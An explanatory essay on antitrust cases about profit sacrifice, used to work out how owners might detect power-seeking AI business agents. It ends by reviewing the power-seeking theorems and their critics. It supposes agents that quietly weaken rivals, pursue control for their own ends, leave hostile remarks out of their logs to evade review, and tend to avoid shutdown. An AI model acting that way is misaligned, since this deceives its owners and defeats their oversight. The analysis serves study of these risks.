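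Plaintiffs have had very little success in predatory pricing cases since 1993. Writing in Antitrust Chronicle in 2022, Kirkwood knew of none who had won at final judgment. In a study of decisions since 2013, plaintiffs won almost 30% of the time, but there were few cases, and the wins only kept lawsuits from being dismissed at an early stage.

This could mean that firms have stopped using predatory prices, or that the rule lets them escape liability. Kirkwood doubts the first explanation. He would drop the recoupment requirement and ask plaintiffs to rebut the defendant's reasons for selling below cost. If a firm called its low price an introductory offer, for example, a plaintiff could show that the product had hardly changed, or that the offer had lasted much longer than necessary to introduce it.

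### American Airlines and the four tests

The American Airlines case is especially useful because the company had estimated the profits of its options before it chose one. In the mid-1990s, the low-cost airlines Vanguard, Western Pacific and SunJet began to compete with American on routes to Dallas/Fort Worth, its hub. American at first matched their fares on a limited number of seats, but later offered many more cheap seats and added flights or larger planes.

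In *United States of America v. AMR Corporation* (2003), the Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals noted that American overrode its own planning models, which had indicated that the extra capacity would be unprofitable. Each low-cost airline eventually left or closed down. American then generally cut its flights and raised its fares to roughly their earlier levels.

*The American Airlines Case* (Edlin and Farrell, 2002) explains that American feared a low-cost airline would set up a hub in Dallas. A low-cost airline's small hub in Atlanta had cost Delta $232 million in revenue. American's chief executive remarked that unless the low-cost airlines were going to leave, there was "no point to diminish profit".

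The Justice Department sued American Airlines in 1999 and estimated that the airline had sacrificed $41 million. The department's experts relied on American's internal accounts, which credited each route with the profit it brought to other routes. A passenger who flies from Wichita to Dallas may continue to Miami, so a cheap fare on the first flight can make sense for the airline as a whole. The accounts already allowed for this innocent explanation. The department then applied four tests.

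| Test | Question | Why the courts rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| One | Did the extra capacity add more to American's costs than to its revenue? | It treated forgone profit as a cost |
| Two | Was the price below average variable cost, measured over 18 months? | The cost figure included many fixed costs |
| Three | Did the route keep losing money by American's 18-month cost measure? | The cost figure included many fixed costs |
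| Four | Did each extra passenger cost more to carry than the fare? | The cost figure included shared expenses that the extra flights hadn't caused |

The courts had a good reason to reject Tests Two and Three. The cost figure covered 97–99% of American's spending, including its flight academy and city ticket offices, and American would have kept paying for much of that even if it had left the route. Edlin and Farrell suggest that some of these costs were less fixed than they seemed, because more flights put more strain on services such as baggage handling even when the airline hires no extra staff. But the department apparently didn't make that argument.

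The Tenth Circuit's objection to Test One is much weaker. The court imagined a route that brings in $20.6 million and costs $18 million to run. The airline adds a flight that costs $500,000 and takes in $1 million, but revenue from its existing flights falls by $600,000. The court considered the new flight profitable and objected that Test One would condemn it. Edlin replies that the flight increased the airline's revenue by only $400,000, which is less than it cost. The airline's profit fell from $2.6 million to $2.5 million, and a test for sacrifice should detect that drop.

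A route can remain profitable even if an expansion loses money. In an example from Edlin and Farrell, an airline runs one flight a day with 100 seats, at a cost of $5,000. It sells 75 seats at $100 each and makes a profit of $2,500. It then adds an identical second flight, and the two flights together carry 120 passengers. Revenue rises to $12,000 and costs rise to $10,000, so profit falls to $2,000. The average cost per passenger is about $83, which is below the fare, but the second flight adds only 45 passengers for $5,000, or about $111 each, which is above it.

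American never priced below average variable cost on any of the routes as a whole. The law firm WilmerHale (2003) explained in a note on the decision that airlines can meet this standard very easily because their average variable costs are so low. An airline can cut its fares sharply and still comply. The Tenth Circuit accepted that other measures of cost might be better in some cases, but it rejected all four of the government's.

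The district court also objected that antitrust law doesn't require firms to maximize their profits. Edlin and Farrell think this misses what the department was comparing. The department's benchmark was American's own first response, which was to match fares on a limited number of seats, rather than a better strategy identified in hindsight. American had tried this response, and in some cases had records of what it earned.

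Recoupment was harder to prove. American had the most to gain from scaring other airlines away from Dallas, and competition that never happened is hard to measure. One government expert assumed that American's behavior had made a new hub 10% less likely, but the district judge dismissed that figure as a "round number". Another expert couldn't name an airline that had stayed away out of fear. Five new low-cost airlines began serving Dallas/Fort Worth between 1997 and 2000. That is evidence against deterrence, although the later arrivals may have felt safer because the government was already suing American.

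The district court also gave American credit for matching its competitors' fares without undercutting them. Edlin and Farrell aren't convinced, because American had a well-known brand and a popular frequent-flyer program, which arguably made its offer better at the same fare. And a firm that sells below cost to match a competitor's price still has to explain why it was willing to take the loss.

Both courts decided the case without a trial, so no jury weighed the strong evidence about American's motives. American added capacity against its models' recommendations, and its chief executive saw no point in giving up profit unless the low-cost airlines left. American probably did sacrifice profit to get rid of them, whether or not the law should have punished it. If so, anyone who treats the rulings as the truth will count a correct inference about American's motive as a false positive.

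### Spirit and Northwest

Spirit Airlines got further with its lawsuit against Northwest. Spirit had begun flying two of Northwest's routes, and Northwest responded with deep fare cuts. According to Kirkwood, Northwest raised its fares sevenfold after Spirit withdrew.

The district court ruled for Northwest without a trial because the airline's revenue from all passengers on the two routes had covered its variable costs. In 2005 an appeals court revived the case, finding that a jury could reasonably treat leisure travelers as a separate market and conclude that Northwest had served them below cost. Hemphill and Weiser note that the appeals court would have let Spirit continue even if Northwest's prices had been above cost. But Northwest declared bankruptcy and Spirit withdrew the suit, so there was never a verdict on whether Northwest's pricing was predatory.

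Whether an airline seems to be losing money can depend on which passengers are counted. Suppose a flight with 100 seats costs $8,000. Twenty business travelers pay $300 each and 80 vacationers pay $40 each, for a total of $9,200, so the flight makes $1,200. But if an observer divides the cost equally among the passengers, at $80 each, the airline seems to lose $3,200 on the vacationers.

An observer can't tell from either figure whether the cheap fares were a sacrifice. If the plane would have flown anyway, carrying a vacationer in an otherwise empty seat costs the airline very little, and $40 is better than nothing. If the airline added the flight after Spirit arrived, to carry vacationers, the whole $8,000 is a cost of competing for them. The observer therefore has to find out what the airline changed in response to Spirit before calculating what the change cost.

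### Price wars in sugar, shipping, tobacco and bromine

Economic historians have studied some old price wars with better data than most courts get. *Predation and Its Rate of Return* (Genesove and Mullin, 2006) examines the American sugar refining industry between 1887 and 1914. Genesove and Mullin could estimate marginal cost without relying on a refiner's accounts because raw sugar was by far the largest cost, its price was public, and a pound of refined sugar always takes about the same amount of raw sugar.

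Genesove and Mullin studied two price wars that broke out after new refiners entered the sugar market. They compared the price of sugar with marginal cost, and also with the price they would have expected under ordinary competition. The second comparison matters because new refiners would have brought the price down even if the dominant company had not been trying to drive them out. Genesove and Mullin concluded that both price wars were predatory. They also argued that a reputation for predation helped the company buy competitors cheaply and discouraged others from entering.

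McGee thought a price war was unlikely to make a rival much cheaper to buy, because the rival's owner would know that the low price was temporary. But Leslie cites a study by Malcolm Burns, which found that predatory pricing reduced what a dominant tobacco company had to pay for its competitors in the years when Standard was building its monopoly. If Burns is right, price wars and mergers can be parts of the same plan, and a history of mergers doesn't rule out predatory pricing.

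Scott Morton's *Entry and Predation* (1997) examines British shipping cartels from 1879 to 1929. The lines in a cartel set rates together. When a new line entered their route, they sometimes started a price war and sometimes let it join them. Scott Morton found that the cartels were more likely to fight weaker newcomers, such as those with less money or experience. She also found letters in which cartel members discussed wanting to drive newcomers out.

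Her method doesn't require calculating how much profit the cartels gave up. If price wars were just the result of another ship competing for the same cargo, a well-funded newcomer should have set them off too. The pattern makes more sense if the cartels fought when they expected the newcomer to run out of money. The owner of many AI shop agents could similarly check whether the agents' expensive purchases are concentrated where a rival is short of cash.

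Letters can also show the purpose of a price war that is threatened but never takes place. Leslie describes Margaret Levenstein's research on an early twentieth-century bromine cartel. The producers' letters to each other were full of warnings about price wars, and the Dow Company's internal letters showed that it cooperated only because of these threats. An observer who waited for Dow's competitors to lose money would have missed how they controlled it.

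These studies can't show how common predation is, since historians choose industries that had memorable price wars and left good records. But they are evidence against the claim that predation almost never happens because it can't be profitable.

### Qualcomm and Icera

Qualcomm sold advanced chips at a loss to two customers between 2009 and 2011 to contain the start-up Icera. In its case against Qualcomm, the European Commission had both cost data and internal documents. Icera had developed chips that customers could upgrade with new software, as Crocioni and Giardino-Karlinger explain in Antitrust Chronicle (Giardino-Karlinger had worked on the case at the Commission). Icera planned to start with devices that connect laptops to the mobile network, then move into smartphones, a much bigger market.

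The Commission compared Qualcomm's prices with long-run average incremental cost, which includes a product's own fixed costs as well as its variable costs. Because a price below this measure can still be above average variable cost, the *AKZO* rule also required evidence of a plan. The Commission relied on internal documents showing that Qualcomm wanted to limit Icera's growth with the two customers and protect its own position in the wider market.

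In September 2024 the European Union's General Court upheld almost the entire decision and reduced the fine from about €242 million to about €239 million.

Qualcomm would have had a much better chance in the United States, where the plaintiff would have had to prove that Qualcomm was likely to recoup its losses. The European judgment rests on more direct evidence than Icera's failure, but it doesn't prove Qualcomm's motive either. Nvidia bought Icera in 2011 and closed its modem business in 2015, and a start-up can fail for many reasons.

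### False positives and false negatives

The old American cases probably include many false positives, at least about pricing. Besides Koller's study, Giocoli mentions Kenneth Elzinga's 1970 study of the gunpowder trust, which had supposedly preyed on 14 companies. Elzinga found evidence of predation against only two of them, and the evidence was hardly conclusive. Since *Brooke Group*, false negatives have become the more likely error. If no plaintiff wins at final judgment, courts avoid wrongly condemning firms at that stage by letting every predator that goes to trial escape liability.

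The Supreme Court chose to let some predatory pricing go unpunished in order to protect innocent price cuts. Hemphill and Weiser reply that missing real predation can also do harm. A rival with higher costs may still keep a dominant firm's prices down, and it may become more efficient if it survives long enough to grow.

Edlin and Farrell describe a method that Joskow and Klevorick proposed in 1979 for comparing the two kinds of error. For each rule, the method multiplies the number of errors of each kind by the harm each error does, then adds the results. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 price cuts are predatory. A strict rule catches eight of them but also condemns 50 innocent price cuts, while a lenient rule catches one and condemns no innocent price cuts.

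If each false positive does $1 million of harm and each false negative does $5 million, the strict rule costs $60 million and the lenient rule costs $45 million. If each false negative does $10 million of harm instead, the strict rule costs $70 million and the lenient rule costs $90 million. Nobody knows the real numbers. Edlin and Farrell argue that courts should at least be more suspicious of monopolists, which have more to gain from excluding a rival and can earn back their losses more easily.

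They also question whether courts should always demand proof of a sacrifice, which they compare to demanding proof of broken windows in every burglary case. A monopolist with low costs can drive out a rival while still making a profit. The most convincing evidence of a sacrifice has been cost data tied to a particular decision, together with forecasts and admissions that the firm had no reason to invent. A rival's failure has been much weaker evidence.

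## The record in cases about inputs and refusals to supply

The grocery agent in the honey example overpaid for something its rival needed, rather than underselling the rival. A business can also weaken a rival by refusing to sell to it, as the bakery did with its rolls. Courts have ruled on both methods, and some of the cases have good records of what a firm knew when it gave up profit.

### Weyerhaeuser's log purchases

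Logs account for up to 75% of a sawmill's costs, according to the US Supreme Court's *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber* (2007), so a mill can't last long if log prices rise while lumber prices fall. Mills that cut red alder in the Pacific Northwest faced both from 1998 to 2001, when Weyerhaeuser was buying about 65% of the region's alder logs. Ross-Simmons, which had run a mill in Washington State since 1962, closed in 2001. It accused Weyerhaeuser of bidding up log prices to ruin it.

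The trial judge told the jury that Weyerhaeuser had acted anticompetitively if it bought more logs than it needed, or paid more than necessary, in order to keep Ross-Simmons from getting logs at a fair price. The jury awarded Ross-Simmons $26 million, which the court tripled to about $79 million.

An appeals court upheld the award in *Confederated Tribes of Siletz Indians of Oregon v. Weyerhaeuser Company*. Judge Nelson's opinion for the court (2005) described stronger evidence than most plaintiffs have. Eugene Novak, a senior analyst at Weyerhaeuser, had written in a memo that it made no sense for log prices to rise when the company dominated the market. He estimated that Weyerhaeuser had given up $40–60 million in three years by overpaying for logs, and he testified that his boss had called this the company's strategy. Weyerhaeuser also tracked its competitors' profit margins and estimated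 whether the weakest could survive particular increases in log prices. It projected that it would pay less for logs once it had less competition.

Weyerhaeuser had an innocent explanation for some of this. It had invested more than $75 million in its mills during the 1990s, and production had increased at every one of them. It had also bought modern saws that got more lumber out of each log, so it could afford to pay more for logs. Weyerhaeuser blamed Ross-Simmons's failure on old equipment and poor management, and pointed out that four new mills had entered the market during the supposed predation.

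The growth of Weyerhaeuser's mills also makes Novak's estimate harder to interpret. If the company could have bought the same logs for less, the whole $40–60 million was a sacrifice. If it had to bid more to supply its larger mills, part of that money was an ordinary cost of expansion. The margin calculations are better evidence of motive, because a company that only wants logs for its own mills has little reason to calculate what price would close another company's mill.

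The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the appeals court's judgment. It extended the *Brooke Group* rule on predatory pricing to buyers, so a plaintiff must prove that the buyer paid so much for the input that its own product sold for less than it cost to make. The plaintiff must also prove that the buyer was likely enough to earn back its losses by paying less for the input later. Ross-Simmons had conceded that it hadn't met this standard, so the Court didn't decide whether Weyerhaeuser had tried to ruin Ross-Simmons.

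The Court gave several innocent reasons for bidding high. A firm may miscalculate its needs, respond to growing demand, try to win customers with a more efficient factory, or stock up in case of a shortage. The Court worried that a looser rule would discourage firms from bidding high for such reasons.

The rule can protect a buyer that makes a large sacrifice. Suppose the lumber from one log sells for $100. A large mill spends $20 on sawing the log, and a less efficient rival spends $30. If the log costs $60, the large mill earns $20 and the rival earns $10. If the large mill bids the price of logs up to $75, it earns $5 per log and the rival loses $5. The large mill has given up three quarters of its profit per log, but the rival would lose in court because the large mill's lumber still sells for more than it costs to produce.

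Lambert (2007), in *Weyerhaeuser and the Search for Antitrust's Holy Grail*, defends this result because a rival as efficient as the large mill would survive. He thinks a jury could have condemned Weyerhaeuser under either the profit-sacrifice test or the no-economic-sense test, so the Court implicitly rejected both as definitions of illegal conduct. But the Court ruled as it did to protect useful competition, which doesn't make Novak's memo or the margin calculations any less informative about what Weyerhaeuser wanted.

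The honey purchase would meet the Court's first requirement, since the grocery paid more for the jars than it could sell them for. It would probably fail the second, because the rival shop is still open and can bid for honey again next year, so the grocery has little prospect of paying the beekeeper less.

### Alcoa's electricity and ore

Weyerhaeuser received the logs it paid for, but Alcoa reportedly made deals with electric utilities that gave it no electricity. *Exclusion and Antitrust* calls these deals a classic example, though it describes them only as an allegation.

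The example depends on whether Alcoa was also a customer of these utilities. Making aluminum takes a lot of electricity. If Alcoa bought power from the same utilities, it may have wanted to secure its own supply, and the payments would not be a pure sacrifice. The example also depends on how much power other utilities could have sold to a competitor. Lopatka and Godek (1992) challenged the standard account of the case in *Another Look at ALCOA: Raising Rivals' Costs Does Not Improve the View*.

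The government also accused Alcoa of buying up more bauxite, the ore that aluminum comes from, than its business needed. The trial judge didn't accept this, and the appeals court that ruled against Alcoa in 1945 left his finding in place. Excess is harder to prove for a mineral than for cream, which spoils. A company can leave a mineral in the ground for decades, so almost any quantity is reasonable if the company expects to grow fast enough.

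The 1945 ruling is a poor guide to motive for another reason. Judge Gorsuch (2013), in *Novell v. Microsoft Corporation*, cites it as an example of an older approach under which a monopolist could be liable just for expanding to meet expected demand. Courts have since rejected that approach, so Alcoa's defeat doesn't confirm the stories about its contracts.

### Standard Oil's railroads

Standard Oil's dealings with the railroads raise a different problem, because the company that gained control may not have been the one that gave up money. Crane explains in *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* that Standard began receiving rebates on its freight in 1868. In some later years it also received drawbacks, which were payments from the railroads on oil that its competitors shipped.

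A railroad may give a large customer a rebate to share the money it saves by running full trains for that customer on a regular schedule. Such savings don't explain a drawback nearly as well. If a competitor pays $1 to ship a barrel of oil and the railroad gives 20 cents of it to Standard, the payment has no obvious connection with the cost of carrying either company's oil.

Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that Standard helped the railroads run a cartel. New refineries were fairly easy to build, unlike new railroads, so the railroads were better able to keep prices high. But each railroad could gain by secretly undercutting the others. Standard prevented this by shifting its own oil between railroads until each had its agreed share of the traffic. In return, the railroads helped Standard acquire other refineries.

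Suppose two railroads agree to carry 500 barrels a day each. One of them secretly offers independent refiners a discount and attracts 50 barrels from the other. Standard Oil then moves 50 of its own barrels from the cheating railroad to the other one. Both railroads are back to 500 barrels, and the one that cheated now earns less on some of them. This works only if Standard ships enough oil to offset any cheating, so the railroads had a reason to want one very large refiner.

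If Granitz and Klein are right, Standard may have profited from the arrangement immediately. The railroads gave up revenue on Standard's oil and got it back through higher freight rates. An observer who studied only Standard's accounts would find an unusually good deal and no sacrifice. The same could happen with an AI agent. If the only dairy in town suddenly offers an ice cream shop's agent cream at half price, the shop's owner should find out what the agent has promised in return.

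### Ending a profitable relationship

In the United States, even a monopoly can generally choose whom to sell to. *Aspen Skiing* (1985) is the best-known exception. The Aspen Skiing Company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and Aspen Highlands owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket that let visitors ski on all four. The larger company then ended the arrangement, although the evidence suggested the ticket was still profitable.

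Highlands offered to buy the larger company's tickets at full retail price to put together its own four-mountain package. The company at first refused, although it sold the same tickets at that price to other people. The Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict against the company. As Gorsuch reads the case, the company ended the arrangement to make Highlands less valuable and force it to sell.

The history of the joint ticket largely solved the measurement problem, because the company had already cooperated with Highlands and knew what it earned by doing so. Its refusal to sell tickets to Highlands at full price is even stronger evidence. If a ticket costs $30 and one more skier adds $1 to the cost of running the lifts, each refused sale gives up $29. The sacrifice is smaller if some of the visitors who were turned away buy a ticket directly from the company, so an observer would still need to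 know how many did.

A past relationship is a good benchmark only if it was voluntary and conditions haven't changed much since. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court considered a complaint that Verizon had deliberately given competitors poor access to its local telephone network. Verizon had shared the network only because a 1996 law required it to, so the Court reasoned that its reluctance to share did not show whether it was giving up profit to hurt competitors. The Court also placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of what the law forbids.

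Gorsuch concludes from these cases that a refusal to deal can be illegal only if the two firms had already dealt with each other voluntarily and, presumably, profitably. This requirement spares judges from inventing a price and other terms. He acknowledges that it may discourage monopolists from ever cooperating with a rival, since they might not be allowed to stop, and may keep them in joint ventures that no longer make sense.

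The requirement would work badly for AI agents. If an agent running a bakery refuses from its first day to sell rolls to a competing sandwich shop, there are no earlier sales to compare with, but the owner may still be losing $50 a day. The owner can instead look at how the agent treats similar customers. If it sells rolls to three cafés for 50 cents more than they cost to make, and turns down the same offer from the one shop that competes with it, those three contracts are the benchmark. Such comparisons call for caution because, as Gorsuch points out, a rival can be more expensive to serve than other customers. The competing shop might be across town or slow to pay.

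European law gives more weight to how a dominant firm treats outsiders in general. In February 2025 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to make an app for electric-car drivers work with Android Auto, Google's system for car displays. Google had never supported the app on Android Auto, so it was not ending an existing relationship. The court held that such a refusal can be illegal even if the app could survive without access, provided the dominant firm developed its platform for other companies to use as well.

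### Microsoft changes its mind

*Novell* shows that an apparent sacrifice of profit can turn out not to be one, even when the companies' earlier dealings give a clear basis for comparison. In June 1994 Microsoft gave other software companies a test version of Windows 95, along with information about namespace extensions, which would let a program such as Novell's WordPerfect show and open items stored elsewhere on the computer. In October Microsoft told the companies they could no longer rely on these features.

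Bill Gates explained in an email that he wanted to hold the extensions back until Microsoft could use them in a way that would be harder for WordPerfect and others to match and would give Office "a real advantage". Novell had to write its own replacement, and its Windows 95 programs came out nine months after Windows 95.

The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and the trial judge then ruled for Microsoft. Gorsuch, writing for the appeals court, upheld that ruling. He accepted that Microsoft had ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, but he also required evidence that it had given up short-term profit in a way that would be irrational except for the harm to competition, and he found none. Windows had about 90% of its market before the change and at least 95% afterward. Even if Microsoft had lost some sales of Windows, it gained sales of Office right away, and Gorsuch thought the company's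 profits across its products should be added together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that withdrawing the extensions cost Microsoft $10 million in profit on Windows and earned it $30 million on Office. Gorsuch would see a gain of $20 million. But suppose also that $25 million of the Office profit came from customers who would have bought WordPerfect if it had been ready on time. Without that harm to Novell, the decision would have lost Microsoft $5 million.

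The American Antitrust Institute objected on similar grounds and urged the court to rehear the case. It complained that the judges had treated Microsoft's purpose in the market for operating systems as irrelevant because the decision was profitable overall, even if the decision had no other legitimate justification. Gorsuch added the profits together because large firms often accept a loss on one product to make another more attractive, and a court that examined each product separately could punish them for it. Novell had also missed the deadline for suing over the market for office software, where the harm was most obvious.

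Elhauge's *Defining Better Monopolization Standards* (2003) identified the difficulty with sacrifice tests. A test that counts all of a firm's actual profits clears some very harmful conduct, but a test that excludes undesirably acquired profits requires someone to decide first which profits those are. An owner investigating an AI agent can avoid choosing between these tests by calculating both figures. The $20 million shows that the agent made money for its owner, and the $5 million loss shows that it needed to weaken a rival to do so.

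Gorsuch also found the email unpersuasive. He wrote that it may have shown a wish to hurt competitors, but it showed no wish to forgo profit. He added that if hostile intent were enough, the law would punish only "the guileless who haven't figured out not to write such things down". Similarly, owners who penalize AI agents for hostile remarks in their logs may get agents that do the same things but leave out the remarks.

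Novell also claimed that Microsoft had given false technical reasons for its decision. Gorsuch replied that the truth would have delayed WordPerfect just as much, so the deception hadn't caused the harm. That makes sense for a lawsuit about damages, but an owner should care much more about a false explanation, because an agent with a good reason for cutting off a customer wouldn't need to invent one.

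According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2017), the lack of a short-term sacrifice was a key reason the same appeals court rejected all three refusal-to-deal claims that Gorsuch helped decide. In one of the other two, *Four Corners*, a hospital refused to work with a particular doctor. Working with the doctor would have been unprofitable, so the hospital sacrificed no profit by refusing. The test is most useful in cases like this, because an owner needs no further explanation when an agent turns down a deal that would have lost money.

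### Drug companies that buy and shelve

Some motives are easier to detect in thousands of decisions than in one. In 2013 the drug company Questcor, which had a monopoly with its drug Acthar, bought the US rights to Synacthen, a potential competitor, and didn't develop it. This case alone proves little about motive, because most experimental drugs fail. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examined whether companies buy potential competitors and leave them undeveloped often enough to show up in the statistics.

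They followed 16,015 drug projects that began between 1989 and 2010. They called a project overlapping if the company that bought it already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way. They mainly compared these projects with others whose buyers had nothing similar. Because both groups had changed hands, the upheaval of a takeover can't easily explain a difference between them. Before the purchase, projects in both groups were about equally likely to be making progress.

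Afterward, the overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show signs of development in a given year. The yearly rate was 13.4% for overlapping projects and 17.5% for the others. To estimate how many deals were meant to kill a project, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that buyers with this aim never develop the drug, and that all other buyers of overlapping projects develop them at the usual 17.5%. If *n* is the share of overlapping deals that are killer acquisitions, then

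13.4% = (1 − *n*) × 17.5%

and *n* is about 23.4%. Since overlapping deals were 22.7% of all deals, killer acquisitions were about 5.3% of the total, or 46 a year. Projects that nobody bought had a higher rate of development, 19.9%. Using that rate instead gives 7.4%, or 63 a year.

Cunningham and colleagues then tested several innocent explanations.

| Innocent explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
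| The buyer kept only the best of several projects | The pattern also held for firms with a single project |
| The buyer wanted the technology | Its later drugs were no more similar to the one it had bought |
| The buyer wanted the scientists | Only 22% of inventors joined the buyer, and they went on to file fewer patents |
| The project was already failing | Development hadn't slowed before the deal, and buyers didn't pay less |

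The last result comes closest to evidence of a sacrifice, since a company that pays full price for a project and then shelves it has given up a lot of money for some other benefit. Two other patterns also suggest that the shelving was strategic. The drop in development was concentrated in markets with little competition, where a new drug would most reduce the buyer's profits. Overlapping deals were unusually common just below the size at which companies must notify the FTC, and projects in those deals were especially likely to end.

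The consulting firm Economists Incorporated, in *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, considers the evidence strong but not definitive. If companies that buy overlapping drugs are at least as likely as others to eventually bring one to market, they may just be selecting the most promising projects. Looking at firms with a single project doesn't fully rule this out, because the buyer has a similar project of its own and may keep whichever is better. The firm also questions the deals' economic importance, since only about 20% of acquired projects show continued development, whether or not they overlap.

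The study's method provides little evidence about any particular deal. By its own estimates, about 23 out of 100 overlapping projects would be victims of killer acquisitions. Of the other 77, about 13 would show some development in a given year and 64 would not. That leaves 87 inactive projects, including the 23 victims, and an observer who picked one and accused its buyer of killing it would be right only 27% of the time. The owner of a thousand shop agents could still use the method to learn whether the agents as a group have a problem, by comparing how often they leave stock unsold when a rival needs it and when no rival does.

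### Which signs held up

Ross-Simmons relied on Weyerhaeuser's market share, rising log prices and the company's falling profits. An ambitious buyer with new saws, or one that overestimated how much lumber it would sell, could have produced all three. The amount a firm buys is no better as evidence when the firm can store it, as the dispute about Alcoa's bauxite shows. Gates's hostile email was also weak evidence, because it fits a plan to make money at least as well as a plan to lose it.

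Refusing a rival's full-price offer while accepting the same offer from others is much harder to explain innocently. So is calculating what price would put a competitor out of business, or paying a supplier solely for refusing to serve someone else. An observer can recognize the refusal and the payment from a handful of offers and contracts, without estimating demand or costs for a whole market. Weyerhaeuser's calculation was useful evidence because the company had made it for its own planning.

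These signs are better evidence that a company tried to weaken a rival than of why it did so. The Aspen Skiing Company wanted the fourth mountain and, as Gorsuch notes, eventually got it. A company that owns every mountain in town can expect to profit from them, so profit could have been the motive. If an AI agent had turned away Highlands's money, its owner would still have to find out whether the agent was pursuing the owner's profit or wanted control of the mountains for reasons of its own.

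## What counts as power-seeking in an AI agent

Running a business requires some control over resources. An agent that manages a café needs coffee beans, money and reliable suppliers, and if it does well it will probably control more of each next year. An owner who suspects an agent of seeking power therefore has to define power first, then decide how much control the job warrants.

### Power as the ability to pursue many goals

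Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "power" for the kind of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. He thinks "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name for the pursuit of it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned a similar idea into a formula. They measure how well an agent could do from its current situation, averaged over many goals it might have:

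POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

- *s* is the agent's current situation, or state.
- *R* is a possible goal, written as a reward for each state, so *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*.
- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. A reward one period from now counts γ times as much as the same reward today.
- *V*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from *s* onward if it always made the best choice for that goal.
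- E is the average over all the goals under consideration.

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over many periods into an average per period.

Suppose an agent has $12,000. In each period it can keep the money or spend it all on either honey or an oven, and it can't undo a purchase. One possible goal gives a reward of 0.2 for each period with the money, 0.5 with the honey and 0.8 with the oven. If γ is 0.9, the agent should buy the oven right away. It collects 0.2 now and discounted future rewards worth 7.2, so *V* is 7.4. Subtracting 0.2 and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8, the reward of the best state it can reach. An agent that has already bought the honey has to keep it, so it scores 0.5.

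POWER is the average of such scores over all goals. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent with money gets the highest of three random numbers, which averages 3/4. The agent with honey gets a single random number, which averages 1/2.

By this measure, the grocery agent lost power when it spent $12,000 on honey, unless its hold over the rival gave it other options. Money is useful for almost any goal, so an agent that sacrifices profit usually gives up some general power. A wish for more options can explain the sacrifice only if the agent got something more useful to it than the money, such as access to an account that it would keep after the owner took the money back.

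### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues proved that one state has at least as much POWER as another for most goals if it offers copies of all the options available from the other. "Most" here refers, unusually, to the ways of assigning the same set of rewards to different states. In the example, there are six ways to assign the rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to the three states. The agent with money scores 0.8 in all six, because it can always move to the best state. The agent with honey matches that score in two and scores less in the other four.

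Another theorem concerns an agent choosing between two paths, each leading to states it can't reach any other way. If one path offers a copy of all the options on the other, that path is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the other. A further result is that, for most goals, agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future avoid being shut down, because an agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever.

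An action that leads to more POWER isn't always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal for a random goal. Taking the first action for its extra options would delay an agent that can reach its goal more directly.

The proofs assume a finite number of states and an agent that can observe all of them and makes perfect decisions. They also require one set of options to contain an exact copy of another, and such copies are often hard to find in a messy environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

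*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents make perfect decisions. In its Pac-Man example, the player either dies, eats a cherry or eats an apple. If these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order, death is the best outcome in only two of the six possible orders. The same tendency to avoid death appears in any decision procedure that can be redirected from death to the fruit by changing its settings.

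The result even covers a player that picks an outcome at random, since the player stays alive in two of the three outcomes. An agent can therefore "tend to seek power" in this sense without wanting anything. The theorems describe which choices are common across many possible agents, so an owner who wants to know why one agent bought all the honey needs other evidence.

### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that these theorems do little to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to cause a permanent catastrophe. Even the second claim doesn't necessarily follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank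 to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

An owner can worry about a shop agent that overpays for honey without accepting the claim about catastrophe. But the difference between finding power useful and pursuing it matters just as much in a shop. Most agents would find a monopoly on honey useful, so its usefulness is very little evidence that this agent tried to get one.

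Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were rearranged. Suppose a man can help an old woman cross the street or rob her, and he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most rearrangements of his values would favor a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. The rearrangements would matter if he could easily have ended up with them. Whether he could depends on his upbringing, or on training in the case of an AI agent, and the theorems don't model either one.

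Thorstad also objects that the theorems ignore the choices AI designers make. He cites work by Dmitri Gallow, who assumed very little about an agent's goals and found that agents would tend to do only a few things: keep their options open, preserve their current goals and leave less to chance. A shop agent might leave less to chance just by keeping more stock.

Another objection concerns how to count options. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. By the logic of the theorems, most goals would now favor entering Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that these states are all much alike, then the number of states was never a good reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown. An owner who counts an agent's options has the same problem. A contract that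 lets a shop order honey in 40 sizes of jar gives it more options than a contract for a single size, but hardly any more power.

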